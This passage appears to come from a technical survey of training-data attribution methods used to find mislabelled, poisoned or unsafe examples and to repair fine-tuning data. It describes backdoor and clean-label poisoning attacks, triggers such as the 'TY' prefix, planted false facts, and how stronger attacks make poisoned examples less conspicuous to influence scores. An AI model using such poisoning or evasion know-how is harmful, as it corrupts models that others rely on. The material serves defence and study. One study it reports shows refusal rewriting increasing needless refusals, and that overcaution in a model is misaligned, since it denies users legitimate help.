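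In 2020 Pruthi and colleagues ran a harder test on CIFAR-10 with their method TracIn, which sums gradient products over saved checkpoints. They changed 10% of the labels to the wrong class to which a correctly trained network gave the highest probability, which resembles a human mistake more than a random flip does. The first 20% of the TracIn ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, at least as good as the result with the 200-label budget above. Influence functions and a third method, representer points, ranked less than half of the wrong labels in the first 20%.

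All three methods used only the network's last layer, so this result doesn't show how well influence functions work in general. The network reached 99.6% accuracy on its training labels, so by the end of training it had learned nearly all the wrong ones. TracIn also used checkpoints from before the network had finished learning them. Averaging the plain loss over the same checkpoints might have worked too, but Pruthi and colleagues did not try it.

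Feldman and Zhang give another reason not to rely on the last layer alone. When they took a network trained on all of CIFAR-100, froze the other layers and retrained the last one, they found 38 images with memorization above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. The frozen layers had already placed the memorized images close to others with the same label, so the last layer had little left to memorize.

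### Does influence beat loss or confidence?

Recent papers mostly compare influence methods with one another, and the differences in how well they find planted errors are often small. *Integrated Influence* (2025) uses 1,000 training images with 10% of the labels flipped, the same proportions as the worked example, and reports similar AUCs for all the methods it tests. On MNIST with 20% wrong labels, *f-INE* (2025) reports that its own method and TracIn perform almost equally well, about 4% better than influence functions and 14% better than TRAK. *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (2025) reports a clearer gain over LiSSA and TracIn, but its method needs a clean validation set.

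Zhu and Cangelosi looked for real errors in the original MNIST training set and judged 16 of the 20 images with the highest self-influence to be mislabelled or ambiguous. That is a very good hit rate for a dataset with so few errors, but they did not check how many such images a ranking by loss would have found.

Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2024) did include baselines that take little compute in *Outlier Gradient Analysis*. Their own method drops the Hessian and looks for training examples with unusual gradients, using either the gradient's length or an isolation forest, a standard outlier detector. They measure length as L1, the sum of the entries' absolute values, or L2, the ordinary Euclidean length. They used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 labelled by crowdworkers, so the label errors are real human mistakes. The table gives test accuracy after they removed the suspicious images and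 retrained, averaged over five runs.

| Images removed by | CIFAR-10, 9% wrong | CIFAR-10, 17% wrong | CIFAR-10, 40% wrong | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 90.9% | 89.2% | 82.3% | 57.4% |
| Low confidence in the label | 91.4% | 90.1% | 83.7% | 60.5% |
| Influence (LiSSA) | 91.5% | 90.1% | 83.4% | 60.5% |
| Self-influence (LiSSA) | 92.1% | 89.6% | 83.0% | 59.5% |
| Gradient length (L1) | 91.9% | 90.7% | 84.2% | 60.3% |
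| Gradient length (L2) | 92.2% | 90.3% | 83.0% | 61.4% |
| Gradient outliers (isolation forest) | 91.4% | 90.2% | 83.7% | 61.0% |

Self-influence beats confidence in the first column and loses in the other three, but the difference is never more than 0.3 points. Some version of the gradient method is best in every column, but the best version varies, and an analyst would have to pick one in advance. The table also lacks a row for removing random images, which would show how much of the gain comes from choosing which images to remove.

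The influence row is a weak test of influence, however, because Chhabra and colleagues measured influence on the total loss of the training set itself. At a minimum of that loss, the training gradients sum to zero, so every example has zero influence on it. Any signal in the score must have come from unfinished training or from a penalty on large weights. The L2 gradient method is close to an influence method, because the squared length of the gradient is the self-influence with the Hessian replaced by the identity matrix.

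Their synthetic test shows that a detection score can easily mislead. It has 20 wrong labels among 250 points, so flagging nothing would score 92%. They report a detection accuracy of 82% for confidence and 96% to 98% for gradient outliers. The two length-based versions reached 98%, but removing the points they flagged lowered test accuracy from 90% to 87%, while removing those flagged by the isolation forest raised it to 96%.

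Measuring influence on a trusted set is a fairer test of the method. In 2026 Li and colleagues trained a network on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, 20% of them with wrong labels, and ranked the training images by their effect on 5,000 trusted images. They measured that effect in three ways: on the loss, on the logit of the correct class, and on the margin between that logit and the highest logit among the other classes. The table gives precision in the top 10% of the ranking, where random inspection would get 20%.

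| Measured on the trusted images | One gradient product | TracIn | LiSSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 51% | 54% | 65% |
| Logit of the correct class | 39% | 83% | 49% |
| Margin | 51% | 70% | 78% |

The best combination found about 3,700 of the 9,000 wrong labels by flagging 4,500 images. Removing those images and retraining raised test accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with 1.1 points for TracIn with the loss. Removing random images lowered accuracy. TracIn with the loss probably did poorly in part because a trusted image the model already gets right has almost no loss gradient, so a few difficult images dominate the average. With the logit, every trusted image contributes.

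The best measure for TracIn was among the worst for LiSSA, and finding this out required knowing which labels were wrong. The trusted set also takes a lot of work, because somebody has to verify 5,000 labels before the ranking can flag 4,500. The comparison doesn't include a ranking by confidence, so we can't tell from it whether that work was worthwhile.

There is still little reason to prefer influence to confidence when the only aim is a list of suspicious labels. For most classifiers, cross-validated confidence is the sensible first ranking. Influence is worth the extra computation when the analyst also wants to know which predictions a wrong label has damaged, or when a model has so many parameters that wrong labels don't stand out in its training loss.

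### Errors that are few or alike

Most of these tests use many errors scattered at random. In *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2025) varied the number of errors and how they were spread, using image and tabular data and TracIn scores from the last layer. Self-influence was the best of four ways to combine the scores when wrong labels were spread evenly over the classes. It performed worse as errors became rarer, and much worse when all of them were in one class.

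Precision falls as errors become rarer partly because there are fewer errors to find, while the number of false alarms stays about the same. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) reports finding more than 90% of the wrong labels in MNIST with under 1% false positives. At rates of 90% and 1%, 100 errors in 1,000 labels would give 90 real finds and 9 false alarms, a precision of 91%. With only 10 errors, there would be 9 real finds and about 10 false alarms, a precision of under 50%. On chest X-rays, the method separated right from wrong labels much less clearly, which the paper attributes to limited data, a more complex model and a Hessian restricted to the last layer.

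Myrtakis and colleagues got their worst results when they summed signed influence over a validation set. They attribute this to cancellation, since an example can help some validation images and harm others. The sort order they describe may also be a cause. A positive score in their convention means that an example helps, yet they sort every score from high to low, which would put the most helpful examples first. Anyone who uses a trusted set can guard against a sign mistake by checking the scores of a few planted errors.

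None of the four scores detected groups of similar anomalies in image data. In one test, the researchers added pictures of clothing to MNIST under a single digit's label. A network learned to classify these pictures with 100% accuracy, and their self-influence was not unusual. This follows from the definition of self-influence, because if one picture is removed, the model still learns the same label from the others.

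### Tracing a bad prediction to poisoned images

Backdoor images support each other in the same way. Suppose a logistic regression has one weight that responds only to the trigger, and $k$ poisoned images carry it. All the curvature along that weight comes from those $k$ images, so the weight adds this much to the estimated rise in an image's own loss when it is deleted:

$$\frac{1}{n}\,s(z) = \frac{(1-p)^2}{k\,p(1-p)} = \frac{1-p}{k\,p}$$

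With one poisoned image and a confidence of 95%, this is 0.053, and with 50 images it is 0.001. A stronger attack makes each of its images look less suspicious because it raises both $k$ and $p$.

An analyst who has caught the model making a bad prediction can search for the training images that caused it, using the triggered input and the model's wrong label as the query. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, tested this method on CIFAR-10. They added a small black-and-white pattern to the corner of 1% of the training images and changed each one's label to the next class, so a cat with the pattern was labelled a deer. The attack almost always succeeded and left accuracy on normal images unchanged.

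For each of 100 triggered test images, the correct results were 50 poisoned training images. The table shows the share of these images that appeared in the top 50 results. The last column averages one divided by the rank of the first poisoned image, so 1 means a poisoned image always came first.

| Method | Poisoned images found in top 50 | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.1% | 0.05 |
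| Gradient product, final weights | 1.0% | 0.22 |
| TRAK | 0.9% | 0.19 |
| Influence function with EK-FAC | 5.8% | 0.50 |
| Similarity of internal representations | 98.5% | 1.00 |
| Information loss | 100% | 1.00 |

The influence-based methods nearly failed, even though the task may have been easier than it sounds. Random choice would find 0.1% of the poisoned images when searching all 50,000 images and 1% when searching the 5,000 in one class, so the methods apparently had to search only one class.

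The probable cause is the factor $1-p_z$ in the influence formula. The network had learned the poisoned images so well that their loss gradients were almost zero, so images that it fitted badly ranked above them. Earlier training checkpoints might help, because the gradients were larger then. That would fit TracIn's success in the language-model backdoor test described earlier, since TracIn uses checkpoints.

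The information-theoretic score avoids the problem by ignoring how well the network fits each label. Tailor and colleagues approximate the trained network as a linear function of its weights and treat its output on the query as uncertain, with variance $v$. The information lost by withholding a subset $S$ of the training data is the resulting rise in entropy:

$$\tfrac12 \log\frac{v_{-S}}{v}$$

If the variance quadruples without $S$, the loss is 0.69 nats. The variance depends on the inputs, not their labels, so an image that the model fits perfectly can still get a high score. The method adds images to $S$ one at a time and accounts for what the earlier ones already explain, so near-copies don't all get full scores.

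The information score barely beat the simplest method in the table, which takes the cosine between the last hidden layer's representations of the query and of each training image. The score also has a noise setting that Tailor and colleagues tuned on held-out data, and a defender may have nothing suitable to tune it on. Representation similarity should therefore come first in a search for a visible trigger. EK-FAC can still help, because it often put one poisoned image near the top, and one may be enough for a person to notice the pattern and search the rest of the data for it.

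Clean-label poisoning leaves no visible pattern, but it may be detectable in the model's representations. In Koh and Liang's attack on the dog and fish classifier, the altered training images moved by less than 1% of the average distance between an image and the centre of its class when measured in pixels, but by about the full average distance when measured in the network's last hidden layer. Koh and Liang noted that a defender might detect the attack in that layer.

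Attackers can also exploit the error that rescaled influence functions correct. For an example with a leverage of 0.95, the real shift in the weights is about 20 times the ordinary estimate. Rubinstein and Hopkins describe a class of poisoning attacks that ordinary influence functions would miss for this reason but rescaled ones would detect.

### Data Shapley: averaging over subsets

Influence functions estimate what an example adds when all the others are present, which is why copies can hide each other. *Data Shapley* (2019) averages over what it would add to many different subsets. Let $V(S)$ be the performance of a model trained on subset $S$, such as its accuracy on a test set. The value of example $i$ in a dataset $D$ of $n$ examples is

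$$\phi_i = \frac1n\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)\big]$$

Equivalently, the Shapley value of example $i$ is the change in performance when $i$ is added, averaged over all orders in which the examples can be added one by one.

Suppose a dataset has three copies of an image, and including at least one of them raises accuracy by 30 points. Removing any one copy doesn't change accuracy, so each has a leave-one-out value of zero. If the images are added in a random order, each copy comes before the other two a third of the time, so each has a Shapley value of 10 points.

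The Shapley formula comes from game theory, where it divides a group's profit among its members. It is the only formula that meets a set of fairness conditions. Roughly, examples that add nothing get nothing, examples that always contribute equally get equal values, and values add up across tasks. This makes it attractive for paying people for data. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that leave-one-out scores and influence functions fall short when fairness is required. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) describes growing use of the method to judge data quality, especially in healthcare.

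A mislabelled example tends to get a low or negative value, because it harms models trained on small subsets, which have few correct examples to outweigh it. But a backdoor leaves accuracy on normal test images unchanged, so the value reveals poisoned examples only if $V$ also counts mistakes on images containing the trigger.

The main obstacle to using Data Shapley is computation. Each random order of 1,000 examples takes 1,000 training runs, so averaging over just 100 orders takes 100,000. *Efficient computation and analysis of distributional Shapley values* (2020) reports that Data Shapley has worked better in practice than leave-one-out and influence scores, but also that it requires heavy computation and that each value holds only for one fixed dataset.

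When each subset contains half the data, Feldman and Zhang's subset method is closer to the Banzhaf value than to the Shapley value, which they describe as closely related to it. The Banzhaf value averages over all subsets with equal weight, so it depends almost entirely on subsets of about half the data. The Shapley value gives equal weight to every subset size, including very small ones. In the example with three copies, each copy has a Banzhaf value of 7.5 points and a Shapley value of 10.

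Scoring examples individually is also a poor way to choose a small training set. When Tailor and colleagues retrained on only 500 CIFAR-10 images, accuracy was 30.8% with randomly chosen images, 23.2% with the top images by EK-FAC influence and 15.7% with the top images by TRAK. Much of the shortfall came from picking too many images from some classes. Accuracy reached 35.3% when they chose images using a version of the information score that measures what each image adds to those already chosen.

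## Choosing and repairing training data for language models

Language models train on documents or, in fine-tuning, on instructions paired with sample responses. Unlike a mislabelled digit, which has one correct label that a reviewer can restore, a request to plan a holiday has thousands of good responses. Even a true, well-written response can teach the model to flatter its users. An analyst therefore has to ask which examples make a particular behaviour more likely, and express that behaviour as a number before computing any score.

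### Length and the choice of target

Scoring examples by a plain product of gradients can favour short responses, whatever they contain, because the usual loss is an average over the tokens of a response. If the gradients for different tokens point in unrelated directions, the size of their average falls with the square root of the number of tokens, so a 4-token response has a gradient five times as large as a 100-token one. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, found this pattern in practice, with the largest gradients coming from short responses.

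Using the cosine instead can also rank short fragments at the top, as it did in Sindlinger and colleagues' fact-tracing tests, so the lengths of the top-ranked examples are worth checking with either method.

Choosing the target takes the same care. If the analyst uses the average loss on a 100-token response, a one-token answer gets 1% of the weight. Li and colleagues measured the effect of the target on science questions, each with an answer and an explanation. They gave some training examples a wrong answer and others a mismatched explanation, then tried to find each kind using different targets. They report the AUPRC, which is roughly the average precision down the ranking. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of bad examples in the data.

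The methods found the wrong answers with an AUPRC of 0.64 to 0.94 when the target was the answer token's logit or margin, and 0.11 to 0.13 when it was the loss on the explanation. The explanation loss worked better for finding mismatched explanations, where gradient similarity scored 0.60 with that loss and 0.24 with the answer margin.

The target also mattered in their context-dependent backdoor experiment on Qwen3-8B, described earlier. The table gives the AUPRC for finding the poisoned 10% of the examples. LESS is a form of gradient similarity described below.

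| Target | Gradient similarity | TracIn | LESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the whole response | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Loss on the explanation | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Logit of the answer | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.18 |
| Margin over the next-best answer | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.21 |

With the default loss alone, gradient similarity and LESS would have seemed useless here and TracIn mediocre. Similarity of internal representations, which takes less computation, averaged 0.49 but varied a lot between training runs. It also flagged 21% of the harmless examples that contained the trigger in other contexts, twice the rate of random selection, while TracIn with the answer logit flagged 0.1%.

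### Influence on an internal direction

Many behaviours have no answer token. A model can be malicious or sycophantic in endless ways, and a score computed from one sample response partly reflects that response's topic and wording. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the response's loss with the activity of a concept inside the model. The concept is a direction $v$ in the space of one layer's representations. It can come from a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained to recognise the concept from those representations. If $a(q,\theta)$ is the layer's representation of a query, the target is $f_v(q) = v^\top a(q,\theta)$, and the influence of a training example is

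$$\mathcal I_v(z,q) = -\nabla_\theta f_v(q)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z)$$

A positive score means extra weight on $z$ would make the concept more active. The published formula omits the minus sign, so copying it should reverse the ranking.

Kowal and colleagues then simplify the score in steps, each of which saves computation:

1. Replace the Hessian with the identity matrix. By the chain rule, the score becomes $-v^\top J_q J_z^\top\,\nabla_a L(z)$, where $J_q$ and $J_z$ hold the derivatives of the layer's representation with respect to the weights.
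2. Replace $J_q J_z^\top$ with the identity too. This leaves $-v^\top\nabla_a L(z)$, which measures how strongly the loss on $z$ pulls the representation along $v$. The query has dropped out.
3. Replace the gradient with a difference between two representations, one with the training response and one with the response the model would write itself. This is called **projection difference**.
4. Drop the model's own response. The **vector filter** that remains is $v^\top a(z)$, a single product for each example.

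Kowal and colleagues call the simple scores first-order approximations, but the error in step 2 has no bound, so only experiments can show whether the vector filter works. Because of step 4, the filter also flags examples that resemble what the model already writes and that would teach it little.

They tested the four scores on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad data makes a model behave badly in general. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets (bad medical advice, insecure code, extreme opinions and faulty school mathematics), each half good and half bad. A language model then rated how "evil" the resulting model was, from 0 to 100. They ranked the training examples by each score, removed the highest or the lowest, and retrained.

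Concept Influence changed the trait more reliably than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. For insecure code, training on the full mixture produced a model with an evil score of about 1, while training only on the top-ranked examples produced a score about ten times as high. The vector filter did well on medical advice and opinions, where the bad data resembled the behaviour under test, but sometimes failed completely on faulty mathematics. For a second trait, sycophancy, projection difference did best on two of the datasets.

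The two gradient methods used the same kind of curvature estimate but different targets, and their scores correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the datasets. A response about violent revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy law suggests why. Ordinary influence pointed to training text about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence pointed to text about oppression, criminality and conspiracy theories.

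On real data, a different method, the vector filter, produced the best model. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OASST1, a set of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2% to 3% are toxic. Fine-tuning raised the model's score on a test of multi-turn conversation from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of the data that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same conversation score of 67, with an evil score of 0.8. The differences in evil score are small on a 100-point scale, and training on less data of any kind gives a model less opportunity to learn bad behavior, so the filtered model should be compared with one trained on a random 5%. The vector filter scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence, which also needs time to fit the curvature.

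### Selecting fine-tuning data for a task

In 2024 Xia and colleagues proposed **LESS**, which uses a few sample problems from a target task, such as mathematics, to choose training examples from a large, mixed pool of instructions. It computes gradients for the adapter weights only and adjusts each training gradient with the Adam optimizer's running averages to approximate the step Adam would take. It then compresses the gradients by random projection, computes the cosine between each training gradient and the gradients of the sample problems, and keeps the examples with the highest values. LESS does not use an inverse Hessian, so it is closer to TracIn than to a classical influence function.

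In *DATE-LM*, a benchmark of attribution methods for language models, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared LESS with simpler ways of choosing training data. They selected examples from Tulu 3, a large public instruction dataset, and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on each selection. The table gives accuracy on MMLU (exam questions), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and BBH (hard reasoning tasks). The last column gives computation relative to random selection.

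| Examples chosen by | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, three draws | 59.4–60.9 | 59.1–60.1 | 65.3–66.3 | 1× |
| Keyword search | 59.5 | 60.2 | 62.5 | 1× |
| Representation similarity | 61.2 | 59.2 | 65.9 | 6× |
| Weighted representation similarity | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 | 6× |
| Gradient similarity | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 | 11× |
| LESS | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 11× |

LESS was no better than random selection on any of the three tasks, and on BBH it was worse than all three random draws. Gradient similarity was worse than every random draw on the other two tasks. Only the weighted form of representation similarity clearly beat random selection, and only on MMLU, where its lead over the best random draw equalled the gap between the best and worst draws. On this evidence, a team should try embeddings before gradients and train on at least one random selection before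 concluding that either has helped.

The selection methods did help a little with pretraining data. Jiao and colleagues continued training a one-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on web text chosen for its similarity to a reference set, then averaged its accuracy over seven tasks. Starting from the later of two checkpoints, average accuracy was 49.8% with random text, 50.3% with either keyword search or gradient similarity, and 50.6% with a classifier that rates how educational a page is. Compared with random selection, gradient similarity took 11 times as much computation and the classifier took 1.07 times as much.

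Even these gains depend on the amount of random noise in the scores. All the methods added noise to keep the selection varied, and the results are for the best amount. With too much or too little, a method could do worse than random selection.

### Finding unsafe or corrupted examples

Jiao and colleagues also hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations and used other unsafe examples as queries to find them. In a harder version, the ordinary data included safe look-alikes, such as polite refusals of toxic requests. Developers add such examples to make models safer, so a filter that removes them defeats that purpose. The table gives each method's AUPRC. A random ranking would score below 0.01. All the methods except the classifiers used Llama 3.1 8B.

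| Method | Without look-alikes | With look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (safety classifier) | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Llama Guard 3 (safety classifier) | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Representation similarity | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| LESS | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Gradient product | 0.37 | 0.23 |

Representation similarity was almost perfect before the look-alikes were added. Adding them barely affected the classifiers, which then led by a wide margin. Influence functions with EK-FAC fell from about 0.6 to about 0.3, though Jiao and colleagues ran them only on models of about one billion parameters. The attribution methods seem to respond to a conversation's topic and style, which a refusal shares with the request it refuses.

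Jiao and colleagues tested removal in one case by deleting the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest and retraining, and found that the models became safer. So a ranking with many false alarms can still be useful if there are few unsafe examples and the analyst can accept losing some good ones.

A classifier is the obvious first tool for finding plainly harmful text, but some fine-tuning examples look harmless and still weaken a model's safety training. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) is about these examples, which toxicity filters are not designed to detect. In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) add that classifiers take a lot of computation to train and recognise only predefined categories. They retrained models after filtering, but their safety tests had only 20 and 30 prompts, so a single response changes the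 result by three to five percentage points.

A later version of that work, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, explains one reason similarity scores miss unsafe text. If only 5 of a response's 50 tokens make it dangerous, an average over all the tokens is 90% noise. The method reduces the contribution of neutral tokens in both the training examples and the queries before comparing them. This considerably improved attribution for filtering jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and detecting gender bias.

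**Representation gradient tracing**, the method proposed in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, also keeps only a small part of each example. It joins two vectors from one layer. The first is the representation of the prompt's last token, which summarises the request. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the representation of the response's first token, which gives the direction in which the model would have to change to begin that response. The score is the cosine between the joined vectors of a training example and a query.

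Li and colleagues planted 250 harmful examples among 4,750 clean ones. In a separate test, they gave 5% of 5,000 examples a backdoor triggered by the prefix "TY". In two more tests, 100 of 1,000 examples taught a false fact, for example that the symbol for silver is Na. The table gives the AUPRC for Llama 3 8B.

| Method | Harmful examples | Backdoor | Silver as Na | Canada as Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
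| Influence function | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| TracIn | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| TracIn with normalised gradients | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| LESS | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Representation gradient tracing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

The gap is very large, and the new method was also fast, taking 0.43 hours with a fully fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter model, compared with 140 hours for LESS. But these tests were easier than they look. "TY" is a rare string that appears in every poisoned prompt and every query, so a keyword search would probably find it, and the comparison does not include one. The tests also had no safe examples that resembled the harmful ones, and in DATE-LM, plain representation similarity scored 0.99 when such examples were absent. In an ablation similar to an embedding baseline, the prompt's representation alone was worse at finding harmful examples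 than the two vectors together.

Gradient methods may have scored near zero on the "TY" backdoor partly because of the choice of target. In the science-question backdoor, TracIn's score rose from 0.48 to 0.87 when the target changed from the whole response to the answer. The "TY" backdoor changed the sentiment of the response, so no single token would have worked as the target, but a contrast between a positive and a negative response might have.

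The researchers trained models on clean data alone, rather than removing the flagged examples and retraining. The clean models almost never showed the backdoor, while the poisoned ones showed it more than 99% of the time. This establishes that the planted examples as a group caused the backdoor, as a retrieval test with planted data requires.

The case for using influence instead of keyword search is stronger for false facts. Jiao and colleagues changed names in the supporting text, for example from Microsoft to Google, so that a search for the original name would fail. For Llama 3.1 8B, the top 50 results contained 31% of the relevant examples with keyword search and 63% with either gradient similarity or representation similarity. On two smaller models, gradient similarity beat both keyword search and representation similarity. In earlier benchmarks, where the wording did overlap, keyword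 search often did better.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

Removal is much less effective for ordinary behaviours than for planted ones, because ordinary behaviours often lack a known, small source. Lee, Rosser and colleagues (2026), in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tried to remove habits that the open model OLMo picks up in fine-tuning. For most habits, no attribution method did better than removing random documents. Filtering out 10% of the documents did not change how often the model told users that their feelings were valid, even though fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and a word like "feeling" or "concern".

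In a further experiment, the team fine-tuned the model on coding problems alone, and it still leaned liberal and presented both sides of contested questions. This explains the failure. If almost any fine-tuning data can bring out a habit, no subset is responsible for it, so ranking examples cannot identify one. The same attribution methods did work on emergent misalignment that the team had planted. The best detector there was a language model asked to judge each example, and a probe was second best.

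Some natural behaviours can be traced to specific training data. In Goodfire's *probe based data attribution*, training OLMo 2 7B on pairs of accepted and rejected answers made it comply with some harmful requests that it had previously refused. Removing the pairs flagged by a probe and retraining reduced this behaviour by 63%, more than removing pairs chosen by gradients or by a language-model judge. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in the flagged pairs reduced it by 78%, which suggests that many of them had been labelled the wrong way round. Leaving out the worst data sources reduced it by 84%.

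### Deleting, upweighting or rewriting

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared three ways of changing the training examples that most influence abstention, in which a model declines to answer a question that has no known answer or rests on a false premise. They used EK-FAC to compute the influence of each of 64,000 instruction examples on the model's probability of abstaining on 300 sample questions, then took 1,600 examples (2.5% of the data) from each end of the ranking. They deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or kept the instructions and replaced the responses. After each change, they retrained from the same base model with the data in the same order.

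Deleting or upweighting training examples did not work reliably in any of the four models, even though influence scores are supposed to predict the effects of these changes. The effects were small, often no larger than those for random examples, and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Changing the weights or the number of examples did not help.

Rewriting did work. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained after the team replaced training responses, each with one of 80 stock refusals. The original responses in "helpful" examples supposedly encouraged abstention, and those in "harmful" examples supposedly discouraged it.

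| Model | Original data | Random rewritten | Helpful rewritten | Harmful rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

The random column shows that stock refusals alone achieve little. Influence also worked better than the simpler ways of choosing examples that the team tried on the smallest model, including the loss, the gradient's length, plain gradient products and a probe for unanswerable questions. The probe tended to choose questions whose existing responses were already refusals, which left little to rewrite. This is the clearest case in the section of influence being worth its extra computation, though the team did not compare it with keyword search.

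Deletion probably had less effect than rewriting because the model could learn much the same thing from the other 62,400 examples as from the deleted ones, while replacing an ordinary answer with a refusal introduced something new, with a large loss and a large gradient. Deletion worked for the science-question backdoor because the model learned the wrong response only from the 500 poisoned examples.

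Rewriting is not outside influence theory, as long as the analyst scores the right change. By the earlier formula for altered examples, a rewrite changes the query's loss by about

$$\frac1n\left[\mathcal I(z_{\text{new}},q) - \mathcal I(z_{\text{old}},q)\right]$$

Luo and colleagues ranked examples by the influence of the original versions alone and rewrote those at both ends of the ranking. When they scored the rewritten versions, the influence of the supposedly harmful examples had changed sign and shifted the most. An analyst who has already drafted the new responses could instead rank examples from the start by the difference in influence between the old and new versions, which would need one more gradient per example.

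The repair had side effects. In OLMo2-7B, rewriting the harmful examples lowered the share of abstentions that were justified from 77% to 68%, while rewriting random examples lowered it to 73%. The side effects were larger when the team applied the method to refusing dangerous requests. Rewriting the helpful examples raised the model's score on one set of harmful prompts from 0.79 to 0.88, but lowered its score on XSTest, which checks for needless refusals, from 0.52 to 0.25. Rewriting random examples gave scores of 0.80 and 0.50.

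Rankings from the one-billion-parameter model also worked on the three larger ones. The effects were sometimes weaker and sometimes stronger than with each model's own ranking, but generally well above random. It is therefore reasonable to do the compute-heavy scoring on a small model.

### A procedure for repairing data

1. **Define the behaviour.** Write a rule that a person or a judging model can apply to a response, and measure how often the model breaks it before and after fine-tuning. Then fine-tune on an unrelated slice of the data, such as coding problems. If the behaviour appears anyway, filtering is unlikely to remove it.
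2. **Build the queries.** Collect a few hundred prompts and keep them separate from the ones used for testing. Use the logit or margin if one token carries the behaviour, a contrast between two responses if a good and a bad version exist, and a concept direction if the wording varies widely.
3. **Score a sample.** Rank a few thousand examples by keyword search, by representation similarity or a probe, with a classifier or judging model, and by influence. At the speeds Kowal and colleagues measured, scoring 64,000 examples would take about an hour with the vector filter and 21 hours with Concept Influence.
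4. **Read the top examples.** Go through the first 100 from each ranking without knowing which method chose them. Look for very short responses, near-copies, and safe examples on a dangerous subject.
5. **Intervene.** Prepare one dataset with the top examples deleted and another with their responses rewritten. Do the same to random examples of similar length and from the same sources.
6. **Retrain a small model.** Use the same data order for every version and several seeds. Test the behaviour on new prompts, along with general ability and needless refusals. With 300 prompts and a rate near 20%, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points either way.
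7. **Decide.** Apply the repair to the full model only if it beats the random version by more than the seeds differ. If the keyword, probe or classifier ranking did as well as influence, use that one for the rest of the data. If nothing beat random, stop looking for culprits and add new examples of the behaviour you want.
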